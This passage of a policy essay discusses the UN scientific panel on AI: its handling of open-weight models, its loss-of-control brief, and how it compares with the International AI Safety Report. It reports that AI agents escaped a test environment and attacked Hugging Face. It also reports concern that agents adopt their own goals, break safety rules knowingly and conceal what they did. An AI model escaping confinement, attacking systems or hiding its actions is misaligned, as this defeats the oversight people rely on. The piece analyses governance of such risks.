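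The two concerns conflict over open-weight models, which anyone can download. A hospital in a poorer country can adapt such a model to its own language, keep patients' data local and continue using the model if the developer withdraws support. But users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot stop them. The panel sets out both sides and calls for better measurement of a model's safety before release. It does not say what level of danger should rule out publishing a model. Such a recommendation might well have breached the panel's mandate and would certainly have divided the governments that appointed its members.

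Elsewhere the panel was less careful about separating evidence from advice. It wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and it called a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. Guterres, who did not have to keep the two separate, told governments "Do not wait" in his remarks at the launch, published by the UN (2026).

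### The brief on loss of control

The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, two days before the Security Council met on the same subject. In it, the panel examined how OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face that summer. According to the UN press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel uses "loss of control" for cases where people can no longer reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own.

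Bengio said that researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, was able to pursue that goal and worked in surroundings that let it do so. All three conditions had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they have done. If so, better security will help only until agents can plan around it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as evidence of safety either.

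Tucker, Dignum (a former member of the Advisory Body) and Ericson objected in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026) that the panel had treated a corporate failure as a technical mystery. They asked why the panel had chosen this incident first, and argued that it had sidelined corporate liability, a well-tested remedy. They also criticised the panel as opaque.

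The criticism is partly right. When a chemical plant leaks, investigators study the faulty valve, but they also ask who skipped the inspection and who should pay. The press release mentions incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but not liability. However, the panel did point to neglected security, and it had said in its July report that liability rules must take account of AI agents. The two explanations are also compatible, because a company can be at fault for running a dangerous test carelessly while the model has a problem that more careful companies do not know how to fix. Liability would give them a reason to look for a solution.

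The brief also tested the ban on policy advice. Two days later at the Security Council, Bengio called for licensing, which the panel he co-chairs could not have recommended in its report. Members serve in a personal capacity and may say what they like, but governments that already distrust the panel may not distinguish members' views from the panel's.

In November the panel addressed development. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises the panel's finding that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models, because systems designed for specific tasks in health and agriculture have already helped. China had requested something similar in February. The panel also plans briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance measures work.

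### Two scientific reports

Governments already had a scientific assessment of AI when they created the UN panel. The countries at the Bletchley summit had commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition appeared in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to that edition, according to Bengio and colleagues, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the report's own advisory panel. The experts had full discretion over the content.

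The Safety Report covers only the capabilities of general-purpose AI, the risks these create, and the safeguards against them. The UN panel must also assess benefits and wider social effects, and its July report covers crop forecasts, teacher training and minority languages. The Safety Report is the better guide for a government deciding whether a new model's safeguards are adequate, but a health ministry deciding whether to buy an AI system at all would learn more from the panel.

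The panel also answers to more countries. The General Assembly appoints its members, hears from its co-chairs up to twice a year and can end its work, whereas the Safety Report began with the few dozen governments invited to Bletchley. This gives poorer countries a reason to trust the panel's findings, but it also lets the United States vote against the panel.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Safety Report are less separate in their science. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, and the panel cites the report for some of its main points, including the warning that clear evidence of a danger may arrive too late to act on. A government that finds this warning in both should not count it as two independent findings.
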